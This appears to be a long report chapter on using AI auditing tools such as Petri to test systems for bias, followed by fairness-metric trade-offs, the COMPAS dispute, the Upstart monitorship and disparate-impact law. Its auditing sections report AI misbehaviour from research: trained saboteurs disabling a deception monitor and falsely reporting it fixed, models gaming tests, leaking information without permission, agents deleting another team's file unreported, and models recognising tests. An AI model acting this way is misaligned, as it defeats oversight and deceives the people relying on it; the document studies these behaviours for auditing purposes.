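Secure rooms and remote access both require a skilled person to examine each model, but language models can now do part of that work. They come closer than earlier software to the AI Guardians that Etzioni and Etzioni imagined in 2016, because they can write their own test questions, follow up on the answers and summarise the results. They also make mistakes that a fixed statistical test would not.

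### From a written concern to a score

Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, uses language models in three roles. The target is the model under test, the auditor holds conversations with it, and the judge scores those conversations afterwards. Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts* explains the process with an example about mental health:

1. A person writes a seed instruction, which describes the situation to test. In the example, it tells the auditor to play someone who is entering a manic episode without realising it, and to see whether the target will support destructive plans.
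2. The auditor plans the scenario, gives the target its background instructions and sends a first message. The invented user has been awake for two days and wants to empty a savings account and drive to Nevada that night.
3. The auditor reads each reply and writes the next message. It can also rewind. If the target urges the user to talk to someone first, the auditor can go back and ask for help with a spontaneous road trip instead. The target keeps no record of the abandoned conversation.
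4. The judge reads the transcript and applies a rubric, a written list of what to look for and how to score it. It gives each item a score from 1 to 10, with a reason that cites particular messages. Here it might give 6 for sycophancy, because the target helped once the auditor had softened the request.
5. People read the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

The judge also scores the audit itself, including whether the auditor carried out a valid scenario and how realistic it looked. Meridian Labs advises checking these scores before trusting the others.

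An auditor could test for bias by recording the reply after the customer gives a name, then rewinding the conversation and giving a different name. But without a script, the auditor may change other details too. *Improving Petri scheming audits with environment blueprints* points out that Petri's auditor normally improvises the user's replies and the surrounding data differently in each run, which makes repeats of the same scenario hard to compare. In a bias test, differences caused by this improvisation could be mistaken for discrimination, so the auditor would need a script for everything except the name.

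Anthropic's first trial of Petri covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions. In some scenarios, the model being tested worked as an agent in a fictional organisation and came across evidence of wrongdoing. Some models tried to disclose it without permission even when the supposed wrongdoing was harmless, such as putting sugar in sweets or pouring clean water into the sea. With Petri, researchers can test a variation like this with a few minutes of work. Without it, they would have to write the emails and documents themselves.

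The same trial ranked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the least risky model overall, slightly ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5. Anthropic had also developed the tool and run the test, which created a conflict of interest. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) partly addressed this by using auditor models from two companies and judge models from three. Each auditor tested each target model on 181 seed instructions, and each of the three judges scored all 362 transcripts, giving 1,086 sets of scores per target.

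Anthropic has since handed Petri's development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that others will see its results as neutral. Petri's third version has an add-on that tests a model with a product's real instructions and surrounding software. This would help with hiring tools, although an outside auditor would have to get those instructions from the provider.

### Searching for a planted fault

Researchers can test an auditor by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether the auditor finds it. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave an AI agent the Anthropic game in which three of four human teams had found the model's hidden objective. The agent could chat with the model, search its training data and examine its internals. It found the objective in 13% of attempts, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. When the researchers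 ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

A second agent did much better at the narrower task of designing and running a test for a behaviour that the researchers named. In 88% of runs, the test correctly distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Most failures involved a few subtle or rare behaviours. A third agent held hundreds of conversations in search of anything worrying and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person then had to review the many transcripts it produced.

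The 88% figure is the most relevant to bias audits, because an auditor checking for sex discrimination already knows what to look for. It may still overstate how well an agent would do on real systems. Bricken and colleagues warn that planted behaviours may not represent those that develop in real models. They also developed their first agent on the hidden-objective game, which may have raised its score there.

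In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built a larger set of targets. They trained copies of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with public weights, to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour they made four versions, combining two ways of teaching it with two ways of training the model not to admit it. An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every run with ten guesses, and a judge model counted the run as a success if any guess was right.

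| What the agent could use | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion, with a helper model | 58.0% |
| Chat and invented user messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Chat and forced opening words, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| Chat and results from Petri | 30.9% |
| Chat and "honesty steering" | 22.3% |

In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a user. The helper model writes many different texts for it to continue. Without the helper, the agent did no better than with chat alone, and in two thirds of runs it never used the tool. Honesty steering shifts the target's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. The agent did worse with it because the targets often reported faults they didn't have, and the agent followed these false leads.

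How the researchers trained the targets mattered as much as the tools. On the easiest type of target, the agent with the best tool succeeded in 86.6% of runs. On the hardest, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. An auditor testing a commercial model wouldn't know which type it resembled, so an audit that found no problems would be hard to interpret.

In Sheshadri and colleagues' tests, tools that used the target's activations sometimes improved on chat, but none matched the best tools that didn't. In the hidden-objective game, however, Bricken and colleagues found that examining internals and searching the training data were key to success. Sheshadri and colleagues did not test a tool for searching the training data, and their agent often failed to follow up the clues it had. For example, one model's hidden fault was writing code that returned the expected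 test answers without solving the problem. A tool showed that its activations related to competitive programming problems, but the agent asked the model generic questions about puzzles and code.

None of the 14 behaviours concerned sex or race. The closest to discrimination was one in which the model gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. The agent rarely discovered this through ordinary chat, because it had no reason to vary the user's employer. When a tool made the target write users' messages as well as its own, the agent succeeded in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. Some of the invented users mentioned that they worked at Anthropic, which prompted the agent to compare users from different AI companies. An AI auditor would need a similar clue to find an unexpected disadvantage, such as one that affects customers from a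 particular town.

The success rates are also little help in judging how often an auditor would make false accusations. All 56 models had something to find, and a successful run could include nine wrong guesses. A bank that received ten allegations of discrimination, only one of them correct, would still need to know which one.

### The person reading the transcripts

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested five versions of Claude, two of them harmless. They trained the other three to sabotage Anthropic's work, for instance by deleting data, but not to hide the sabotage. When asked to repair a program that monitored other models for deception, one saboteur switched off the program's detection and reported that the program was fixed.

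Anthropic's version of Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions. Its final report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. A researcher who didn't know which models were which then had two hours to read the highest-scoring transcripts and the reports, and classified all five models correctly.

The judge had flagged the sabotage in almost all the individual transcripts where it occurred, but the evidence disappeared when the system summarised thousands of conversations, many of which contained other odd behaviour. Averages would cause the same problem in a bias audit. If a lending assistant insulted one customer in a thousand because of their religion, its average score for courtesy would still be excellent.

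The test was small, and saboteurs that tried to hide would have been harder to catch. The harmless models were also more erratic than the versions of Claude that Anthropic sells. Treutlein and colleagues note that the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the harmless models had behaved as well as those versions. The result still supports having people read the worst transcripts before anyone relies on the summary.

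### Gray Swan's public tracker

Buyers often want to compare products from several providers on the same test. The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026, which publishes results from 17 benchmarks. One measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

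OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and 50.9% for Grok 4.7. The company that made a model is a poor guide to how often it cheats, since two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs.

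Differences this large are informative, but small ones may not be. Each figure is an average over 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in a fifth of its runs of one scenario and never in the others would score 0.8%. Replacing that scenario could change how the best models rank. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that developers don't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the items are a sensible sample of real work.

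The tracker covers bias as one of nine risk areas, and InternetUA lists ideological bias among the benchmarks. Ideological bias is different from a lender turning away more women than men, and a low cheating rate does not measure either. The cheating results do matter when choosing an AI auditor, because an auditor that takes shortcuts to finish its task might report tests it never ran. In Treutlein and colleagues' experiment, the most worrying transcript from a harmless model showed it acting as a monitor and giving a false report.

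### When the judge is wrong

Many judge models check for things that people could check themselves if they had time. The usual test of such a judge is therefore to have people score some of the same conversations and compare the results, but the percentage of scores that match can be misleading.

Suppose an assistant discriminates in 20 of 2,000 conversations. An AI judge catches 18 of them and wrongly flags 99 of the other 1,980, or 5%. It agrees with a careful human reader on about 95% of the conversations, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 99%. Only 18 of the first judge's 117 flags, about 15%, are correct. Reporting the share of flagged conversations as the rate of discrimination would give a figure of nearly 6%, when the true rate is 1%.

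People can correct the false alarms by reading all 117 flagged conversations. The missed cases are harder to find because 2 are among the other 1,883 conversations. A reviewer who read 200 of those at random would have about a 20% chance of seeing at least one missed case.

Government testers have dealt with both false alarms and missed cases when using AI to search records of other models' work for cheating. The UK AI Security Institute revised its monitoring model several times to reduce false alarms, then tested it on cases that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed. It treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds. NIST, the US standards institute, had people confirm every successful instance of cheating that it reported. It cautions that its figures reflect what its tool detected and are not "an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".

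In a bias audit, the judge's errors may also differ between groups. A judge might, for example, give higher scores to long, polished answers or to answers in the style of its own family of models. If a lending assistant gives short answers to short messages, and younger customers write shorter messages, the judge could report worse service for younger customers even if every answer was equally useful. To rule this out, people would need to check a sample of conversations from each group, including some the judge did not flag. These reviewers may also disagree with each other, so a good check would record how often two of them agree before counting a disagreement with either as the judge's error.

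Using judges from several companies, as Anthropic did, reduces the influence of any one model's preferences but doesn't remove the shared blind spots that Shark warned about in Route Fifty. Shark gave no test evidence, but some hiring research supports the warning. When Karvonen and Marks added realistic details to their prompts, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all favoured the same groups of applicants. A panel of those models might therefore agree that a biased shortlist was fair. This risk is lower when a judge records a fact, such as whether the assistant asked for an extra document, than when it decides whether the customer deserved a loan.

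### A rubric for a loan assistant

Suppose a bank has a chat assistant that tells customers whether they should apply for a loan, and it wants to know whether the assistant treats women worse than men. The auditor will run 1,000 pairs of conversations, and the judge will mark each one. The bank first needs a rubric, which might look like this:

| Part | Wording | What somebody had to decide |
|---|---|---|
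| Groups | Compare customers with women's names and customers with men's names | Whether to test race and age as well, or combinations such as older women |
| Held constant | Keep the income, debts, job and loan amount the same within each pair | Whether to look for disadvantages that arise through part-time work or career breaks |
| What counts | Mark a conversation if the assistant advises against applying or asks for extra documents | Whether to count tone, or personal remarks |
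| How large | Fail the assistant if it treats women worse by more than 2 percentage points | Why the limit is 2 points rather than 1 or 5 |

Suppose the judge marks both conversations in 100 pairs, only the woman's in 45 and only the man's in 15. The assistant has discouraged or delayed 14.5% of the women and 11.5% of the men, a gap of 3 points with a margin of error of about 1.5. It would clearly fail if the limit were 1 point and pass if it were 5. The gap exceeds the limit of 2, but by less than the margin of error, so the verdict depends on whether the bank or its critics have the burden of proof.

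Suppose that in another 40 pairs, the assistant suggests that the woman discuss the loan with her husband but makes no such suggestion to the man. The rubric doesn't mention this, so the judge ignores it. If the bank had included it in the rubric, the judge would have marked only the woman's conversation in 85 pairs. The gap would have been 7 points, and the assistant would have failed even with a limit of 5. Both verdicts come from the same conversations, and the judge makes no mistake in either.

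Software can also draft the rubric. Meridian Labs' *Petri Bloom* describes a tool that turns a short description of a behaviour into scenarios and a detailed 1–10 scale. The tool covers more than 20 behaviours, including political bias. Using it saves work and may suggest cases the bank had overlooked. But if an employee enters "treats women unfairly" and accepts the draft, nobody with the authority to make the choices in the table has made them. Some reasonable choices conflict, so a better drafting model couldn't satisfy all of them. Because the tests depend on what the user entered, Meridian Labs recommends publishing the full configuration with any results.

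### Why a score is not yet a certificate

The judge's 1–10 scale can look more exact than it is. Treutlein and colleagues say that their absolute scores have no meaning, because the scores depend on an arbitrary mix of scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic similarly warns that Petri 2.0's scores are useful mainly for comparing models. When it rewrote scenarios so that opportunities for drastic action appeared later and less obviously, several models acted drastically less often, probably because some of them missed the opportunities. A low discrimination score on such a test, unlike a properly sampled selection rate, would not show what share of real customers suffer discrimination.

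Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. The UK AI Security Institute found that models could still reliably distinguish its alignment tests from ordinary use when asked.

To certify the loan assistant, an auditor would need an agreed rubric, fixed scripts, a sample of typical customers and a judge with known error rates for each group, as well as the usual requirements of an audit. Petri and similar tools generate the conversations and do a first review of them, at a scale no human team could match.

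The conversations are useful even without a certificate. If a person confirms that an assistant told a woman to consult her husband but did not tell an otherwise identical man to consult his wife, the bank has a specific fault to investigate, whatever the average score. A regulator could use the same tools to decide which lenders to examine first, then ask those lenders for the records and access that a full audit requires. A low score should not exempt the others, because in *AuditBench* the agent using ordinary chat missed the planted behaviour in almost two thirds of its runs.

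## Why can't the software decide what counts as fair?

A program can calculate any fairness measure that a bank or regulator names, and a language model will recommend one if asked. But the common measures conflict, so choosing one protects some people at the expense of others, and statistics about a system can't determine whom to protect.

### Four measures of one tool

Suppose an employer uses a tool to choose interviewees from two groups of 100 applicants each. Group A has 50 qualified applicants and group B has 20. The tool selects 50 people from group A, of whom 40 are qualified, and 20 from group B, of whom 16 are qualified.

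| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Share of qualified applicants whom the tool selects | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | Pass |
| Predictive parity | Share of selected applicants who are qualified | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | Pass |
| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified applicants whom the tool selects | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) | Fail |
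| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants whom the tool selects | 50 of 100 (50%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | Fail |

Qualified applicants have the same chance of an interview in either group, and the same share of each group's shortlisted applicants are qualified. But an unqualified applicant from group A is four times as likely to get an interview as one from group B. The impact ratio is 0.4, half the four-fifths threshold.

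In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity as an alternative to demographic parity. They objected that demographic parity permits careless choices from one group and can rule out a tool that makes no mistakes. In the example, such a tool would select the 50 qualified people in group A and the 20 in group B, so its impact ratio would also be 0.4. An auditor who saw only selection rates couldn't tell the two tools apart.

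One advantage of demographic parity is that it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of who is qualified. If the employer's records undervalue people from group B, the true number of qualified applicants may be higher than 20. A tool could then pass the other measures by repeating the employer's mistake.

### Why no tool can pass all four

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) explains the pattern with an equation that applies to any tool that gives yes-or-no answers:

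FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Here p is the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified. Equal opportunity requires every group to have the same true positive rate (TPR), the share of qualified people whom the tool selects. Predictive parity requires the same positive predictive value (PPV), the share of selected people who are qualified. Predictive equality requires the same false positive rate (FPR), the share of unqualified people whom the tool selects.

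The equation comes from counting. In group B, the tool selects 80% of the 20 qualified people, which is 16. Since 80% of its choices are qualified, it makes one wrong choice for every four right ones, so it also selects 4 unqualified people. Group B has 80 unqualified people, so the false positive rate is 5%. In group A, the tool makes 40 right choices and 10 wrong ones, but there are only 50 unqualified people, so the rate is 20%. The equation gives the same rates, with 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 for group A and 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05 for group B.

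Only p differs between the groups. That difference forces their false positive rates to differ too, unless the tool makes no wrong choices or finds no qualified people. The selection rate also depends on p, because it equals p × TPR ÷ PPV. When a tool has the same TPR and PPV in both groups, its impact ratio is therefore the ratio of their base rates, here 20 ÷ 50.

The employer can improve one measure at the expense of another. To give group B the same 20% false positive rate as group A, the tool would have to select 16 of group B's unqualified applicants along with the 16 qualified ones. Only half of the people selected from group B would then be qualified, compared with 80% from group A, and the impact ratio would still be only 0.64. To reach 0.8 without changing the selections from group A, the tool would have to select 40 people from group B, at least 20 of them unqualified.

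In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions. Calibration within groups means that, within each group, if the tool gives some people a 70% chance of being qualified, about 70% of them are. Balance for the positive class means that qualified people have the same average score in both groups, and balance for the negative class means the same for unqualified people. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly.

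The reason takes a few lines of algebra. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p. If qualified people score x on average and unqualified people score y, then

p·x + (1 − p)·y = p

which rearranges to (1 − p)·y = p·(1 − x). The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the groups have different values of p, the equation can hold for both only when y is 0 and x is 1, which means that every unqualified person scores 0 and every qualified person scores 1.

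Kleinberg and colleagues point out that this conflict arises however the scores are produced. An employer who replaced the software with a panel of recruiters would still face it, but would find it harder to measure.

### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016, this conflict became a public argument over COMPAS, the commercial tool whose method the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of thousands of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. Its *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the results and counts a medium or high score as "higher risk".

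| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those not arrested again whom COMPAS had rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those arrested again whom COMPAS had rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those rated higher risk who were arrested again | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded from the first two rows that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that sold it, relied on predictive parity, the third row. It rejected ProPublica's finding outright in its *Response to ProPublica* and argued that a test that is right equally often for every group cannot be biased.

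Both sides had calculated their figures correctly from the same data. In it, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the equation shows that results for the two groups could not be equal on every measure at once. If COMPAS had had the same PPV (61%) and TPR (63%) for each race as it had for defendants overall, the false positive rates would still have been about 42% for Black defendants and 26% for white defendants. On this calculation, the difference in base rates alone accounts for about 16 points of the 21-point gap in actual false positive rates.

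Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* that a data-processing mistake had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake affected the predictive values that Northpointe relied on but had little effect on the error rates that ProPublica emphasised. The conflict arises whenever base rates differ, so it doesn't depend on the exact figures.

ProPublica's measure matters most to a defendant who would not have reoffended and wants to know the risk of getting a bad score anyway, while Northpointe's matters most to a judge who has a score and wants to know how far to trust it. Chouldechova shows that if judges gave one year in prison to everyone with a low score and three years to everyone with a higher one, then among defendants who would not have reoffended, Black defendants would serve about five months longer, on average, than white defendants.

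Some agencies use risk scores to decide who gets extra support. A high score is then a benefit, and the people with the most reason to complain are those who needed help but got a low score. An auditor could see the same table of results whether a high score helps or harms people, so they would need to know how the agency used the scores to say which error was worse.

The table also records arrests, which are not the same as crimes. ProPublica quotes a 2013 study of a different risk score, which suggested that bias in the justice system may distort the measurement of "true" reoffending. If police watch one neighbourhood more closely, they will arrest more of its residents for the same conduct, and the data will show a higher base rate. Hardt and colleagues proved more generally that situations people would judge differently can produce identical statistics on predictions, outcomes and groups,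 so no test based only on those statistics can tell those situations apart.

ProPublica's *Bias in Criminal Risk Scores Is Mathematically Inevitable, Researchers Say* reports that Chouldechova later reinterpreted the COMPAS scores so that they were wrong equally often about Black and white defendants. Among defendants rated higher risk, the share who reoffended stayed at 59% for white defendants and rose from 63% to 69% for Black defendants. A judge would then have had to read the same label differently depending on the defendant's race. Broward County officials said they had changed nothing in response to the investigation or the research.

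### Closer groups and better predictions

The theorems may seem less important in practice, since no auditor demands exactly equal results. If a gap of 4 percentage points is acceptable, a tool may be able to pass several measures at once. Better data could also help by making the tool more accurate. Hardt and colleagues note that equal opportunity is easier to satisfy as accuracy improves, and that the measure gives the company a reason to collect better information about groups it understands poorly. Nathan Srebro told ProPublica that without equal error rates, one group ends up "paying the price for the uncertainty".

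In the example table, either the groups or the tool changes, while the true positive rate (TPR) and positive predictive value (PPV) stay the same for both groups.

| Qualified people in groups A and B | TPR and PPV | Gap in false positive rates | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 20 | 80% | 15 points | 0.40 |
| 50 and 45 | 80% | 3.6 points | 0.90 |
| 50 and 20 | 95% | 3.8 points | 0.40 |

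With a tolerance of 4 points, either change would bring the false positive rates close enough. This agrees with a second theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues, under which a tool can nearly meet all three of their conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. So the conflict is mild for some decisions but severe for others, including predictions of reoffending, where COMPAS was right about 61% of the time.

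However, the more accurate tool in the last row has the same impact ratio as the original. Better predictions reduce the conflict between the measures that count errors, but they don't bring demographic parity any closer while the base rates stay the same.

Base rates can change if the employer recruits more widely or redefines the job. They can also change with the definition of the outcome, as when Obermeyer and colleagues changed the hospital tool's target from cost to chronic illness. Both targets were in the data, and people had to decide that illness was a better measure of need.

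### The Upstart monitorship

After choosing a fairness measure, an auditor must still choose which groups to compare. COMPAS had similar predictive values for Black and white defendants, but ProPublica estimated that 61.2% of men rated high-risk reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5% of women rated high-risk. An auditor using predictive parity could therefore pass the tool on race but fail it on sex.

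The auditor also needs a threshold for action, and somebody has to decide how much accuracy the provider should give up to reduce a disparity. US lawyers use the term "less discriminatory alternative" for a different model or practice that meets the same business need with a smaller disparity. Software is well suited to looking for one because it can train many versions of a model with different settings and inputs, then list the accuracy and impact ratio of each. But the most accurate version rarely has the smallest disparity.

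Upstart, an American lending platform, spent more than three years on this problem. It uses AI to assess loan applicants, partly on their education. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that people who had attended colleges serving mainly minority students paid more than otherwise similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, test its model as an independent monitor. Upstart gave the monitor much more than query access, sharing data, modelling techniques and other internal information.

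Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the final report, found no evidence that any single input was a close substitute for race, national origin or sex. It did find that the model approved Black applicants at a significantly lower rate, and it identified an alternative that would probably have reduced the disparity. Upstart adopted nearly all of the monitor's recommendations, but the parties couldn't agree on when a slightly less accurate model was accurate enough.

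To illustrate the disagreement with invented numbers, suppose the existing model scores 80.0 on an accuracy test, and its real performance probably lies between 79 and 81. An alternative with a smaller racial disparity scores 79.5. Relman Colfax would have treated the alternative as accurate enough, because 79.5 is within the existing model's likely range. Upstart compared the two models directly. Because both can be tested on the same applicants, the difference between them might be measured quite precisely, say as between 0.4 and 0.6 points, which would make the alternative clearly less accurate.

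Upstart's comparison is better for detecting whether two models differ at all, for the same reason that paired tests need fewer queries than separate samples. But the monitor was concerned that a real difference could still be too small to matter to the business. The evidence on this was mixed. Relman Colfax found that an alternative could be essentially indistinguishable from the existing model at predicting default, but Upstart's model also predicts early repayment. Some lenders accept a performance drop of up to a fixed limit, such as 5%. Upstart replied that its business depends on offering the most accurate predictions possible, and that the investors who fund its loans are very sensitive to accuracy.

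Relman Colfax warned that Upstart's approach, which rules out any alternative model with a measurable drop in accuracy, could make testing pointless. Developers build the existing model to score as high as possible on the chosen accuracy test, so an alternative will usually score a little lower. A lender may therefore search thoroughly every year and never change its model. This is a strong argument, though Upstart said its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, a claim the monitor had not verified. Relman Colfax conceded that a court might prefer Upstart's approach and that there was no single right answer.

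Upstart and the monitor also had a smaller disagreement about how to search for alternatives. Upstart agreed to search whenever an impact ratio fell below 0.90, but planned to use its newest technique only below 0.80 because of the cost. The monitor wanted that technique used for any ratio below 0.90. The monitor also left some people out of the disparity tests, including Native American and multiracial applicants, because its estimates for them were not reliable enough. It would not recommend an alternative that helped Black applicants but created a significant new disparity for another group, such as women.

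### When is an unequal outcome discrimination?

The monitor based its search on the US legal doctrine of disparate impact, under which a practice that applies the same rule to everyone can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Disparate treatment, by contrast, means treating people differently because of a protected trait. The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* in 1971, and Congress added it to Title VII, the main federal law on job discrimination, in 1991.

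Under the traditional test, a disparity only starts the inquiry. The company can respond that the practice serves a legitimate business need, and the person complaining can then try to show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve it too. The employer with the impact ratio of 0.4 might win by showing that its tool was accurate and that nobody had found a fairer one that worked as well.

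President Trump signed an executive order against disparate-impact liability on 23 April 2025. In *President Donald J. Trump Signs Landmark Order to Restore Equality of Opportunity* (2025), a summary of the order, the White House argues that such liability violates the constitutional guarantee of equal treatment because it requires policies that rebalance outcomes along racial lines. The order directed federal agencies to make enforcement a low priority, according to the National Association of Realtors' *Executive Order Targets Disparate Impact Liability*. It also directed the attorney general to examine whether federal authority overrides state laws.

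The worry about pressure on employers has some basis. An employer that fears a lawsuit might find it cheaper to adjust its choices until the impact ratio reaches 0.8 than to defend an accurate tool in court. In the example, that would mean interviewing at least 20 unqualified people from group B or rejecting qualified people from group A. Hardt and colleagues' method for equalising error rates can require different cut-offs for different groups. Relman Colfax notes that, with few exceptions, using a protected trait in a credit model is illegal disparate treatment.

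The case for the doctrine is that unjustified harm often involves no intent. The hospital tool, for example, put Black patients at a disadvantage without anyone having to intend it. A rule limited to intent would have given those patients little basis for complaint, even though a fairer target existed. It would also make outside audits less useful, since query access can reveal a disparity but not what the developers intended.

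Federal agencies have since acted on the order. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau removed disparate impact from its main rule on credit discrimination, effective 21 July 2026 (Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*). The bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed (Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). Critics argue in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the change contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, courts and regulators. The Education Department dropped its own disparate impact rule in July (ABC News' *Education department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026)), and the health department has done the same (KFF's *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination* (2026)).

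The most important change for hiring tools came on 9 June 2026, when the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) had been reading Title VII unconstitutionally, including in the guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. Knappenberger (2026) reports in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* that the opinion would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination. It would also require any proposed alternative to be equally effective, which is close to Upstart's position. The EEOC has since sent a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

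These decisions leave many disparate-impact claims in place. National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the opinion does not amend Title VII or end private and state-law claims. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026) explains that the credit rule mainly affects products such as credit cards and personal loans. Many mortgage lenders still face disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, and states such as New Jersey keep their own laws. An employer whose tool has an impact ratio of 0.4 is therefore unlikely to hear from a federal agency, but could still lose a case brought by a rejected applicant or a state regulator.

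## What happened when New York City required bias audits?

A rejected applicant is unlikely to bring such a case without knowing how the employer's tool treats different groups, and few employers volunteer that information. New York City's Local Law 144, enacted in 2021 and in effect since July 2023, requires employers to publish it. The law was the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. It specifies a measure and the groups to compare, but not how large a disparity is acceptable, so its record shows what a fairly minimal standard can achieve.

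### What the law requires

The law covers employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" in hiring or promotion. Under the city's rules, software counts as such a tool only if the employer relies on its score or ranking alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including those made by people. An employer that gives the score the same weight as an interview may therefore be exempt, while a competitor that gives the score the most weight must have the same software audited.

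Employers must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary on their website and tell candidates that they use it. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes the auditor as an expert with no financial stake in the company or the outcome. But the employer chooses and hires the auditor. Candidates can ask for a different kind of assessment, though the employer doesn't have to offer one unless another law requires it.

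The auditor must calculate selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law doesn't cover age, disability or pregnancy. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research that found industry lobbying helped shape both these omissions and the definition of a covered tool. The law also sets no passing score and doesn't require employers to fix anything the audit finds. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.4 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although other discrimination laws would still apply.

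### Auditing two tools

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job. One tool selects applicants for interview, while another only scores them. For the scoring tool, auditors use the share of each group that scores above the median instead of the selection rate. The table includes only two racial groups to keep it short.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Impact ratio | Above median score | Impact ratio |
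|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 400 | 160 (40%) | 1.00 | 212 (53%) | 1.00 |
| White women | 400 | 152 (38%) | 0.95 | 204 (51%) | 0.96 |
| Black men | 100 | 38 (38%) | 0.95 | 46 (46%) | 0.87 |
| Black women | 100 | 28 (28%) | 0.70 | 38 (38%) | 0.72 |

For the selection tool, the ratio is 0.91 for all women and 0.85 for all Black applicants. Only the categories that combine race and sex show how much worse Black women do.

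The scoring calculation has another weakness, because employers rarely interview everyone above the median. Suppose this employer interviews the 100 highest scorers, 59 of them men and 41 women. Men then have an 11.8% chance of an interview and women 8.2%, for a ratio of 0.69. The published audit would show a ratio of 0.94 for women, because 258 of 500 men and 242 of 500 women scored above the median.

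### The four-fifths rule

Employers and researchers tend to judge these ratios by the four-fifths rule, although Local Law 144 doesn't mention it. A California state committee on employment testing devised the rule in the early 1970s, and federal agencies, including the EEOC, adopted it in their 1978 guidelines on selecting employees.

The EEOC has called the four-fifths rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it has never been the legal definition of discrimination. A ratio below 0.8 can prompt an investigation but doesn't prove a violation, and a higher ratio doesn't guarantee that an employer will win in court. The rule's standing has weakened further in 2026 because the EEOC is seeking to withdraw the guidelines that contain it.

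The rule is unreliable for small groups. If a tool gave every applicant a 50% chance of selection and each of two groups had 20 people, chance alone would produce a ratio below 0.8 about 46% of the time. With 1,000 people in each group, this would almost never happen. In large samples, the rule can miss a real disparity. A tool that selected 50% of 10,000 men and 42% of 10,000 women would pass with a ratio of 0.84, although chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

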